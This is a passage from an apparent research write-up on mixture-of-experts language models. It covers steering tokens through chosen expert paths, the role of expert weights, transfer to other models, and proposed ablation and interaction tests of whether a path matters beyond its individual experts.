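Steering also changes the experts' weights, not just the path. A top expert normally has a weight of about 0.42 in this model, but steering raises it to about 0.96, which leaves almost no weight for the other seven. A smaller push already made the target the top expert at every steered layer, and the probability of clock-time tokens was then 0.14. The standard push raised that probability to 0.46 without changing the top-1 path, so much of the effect comes from the weight.

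Athmaram and colleagues tested this by setting the religion experts' weight to 0.42. Religious words became 3.45 times as likely as in the unsteered model, with a wide 95% interval of 1.4 to 9.8. On a second list of words that was not used to build the path, the increase was not statistically significant. At a weight of 0.125, an equal share for each of the eight experts, the effect disappeared. Under full steering, random experts that were active as often as the religion experts had a much smaller effect, so the choice of experts matters.

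The results carried over only partly to other models. In OLMoE, the clock-time path had no effect until the researchers kept the experts' total weight at its normal level. The share of digits then rose from 4% to 28%, but only 4 of 40 outputs began with a valid time. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the religion path did not make religious words more likely.

### Is the path more than its experts?

These experiments show that forcing a token through a chosen set of experts can change the output, but not that the model needs those experts when it routes the token normally. Athmaram and colleagues began to test this by removing one expert from the path that religion and clock-time prompts naturally take. The loss was no greater than when they removed another active expert, perhaps because the remaining experts compensated. They leave removing a whole path to future work.

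That test would block the path's expert at every layer for colons in real clock times, so that the router has to use its next choice. The control would block a different active expert with a similar weight at each layer. If the path matters, blocking its experts should reduce the probability of a valid time much more than the control does. The prompts would need to leave some doubt about the next token, because the model was 99.98% certain on the clock-time prompts used so far.

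Even a large drop in score could come from several experts that each matter separately. The path has an effect of its own only if the experts' combined effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. If replacing one expert lowers the score by 2 and replacing another lowers it by 3, replacing both should lower it by 5 when the effects add up. A drop of 9 would mean the combination matters.

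For each question, Xu and colleagues measured 32 combinations of two or three replacements, then tried to pick the five with the largest effects by adding up the effects of the single replacements. They found 69% of the true top five in Qwen3.6 and 77% in Gemma 4, and their picks had 90% and 94% of the true top five's total effect. So the separate effects explain most of the ranking, but not all of it. The experiment changed only two or three layers at a single token, which is far from testing a path through 48 layers.

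All these tests of finished models used MoEs. In a DNA, the module also determines which tokens can attend to each other, so the same intervention would change both the parameters applied to a token and the tokens it can attend to. To separate the two effects, a researcher could apply the new module's parameters to the token but let it attend to the tokens in its original module.
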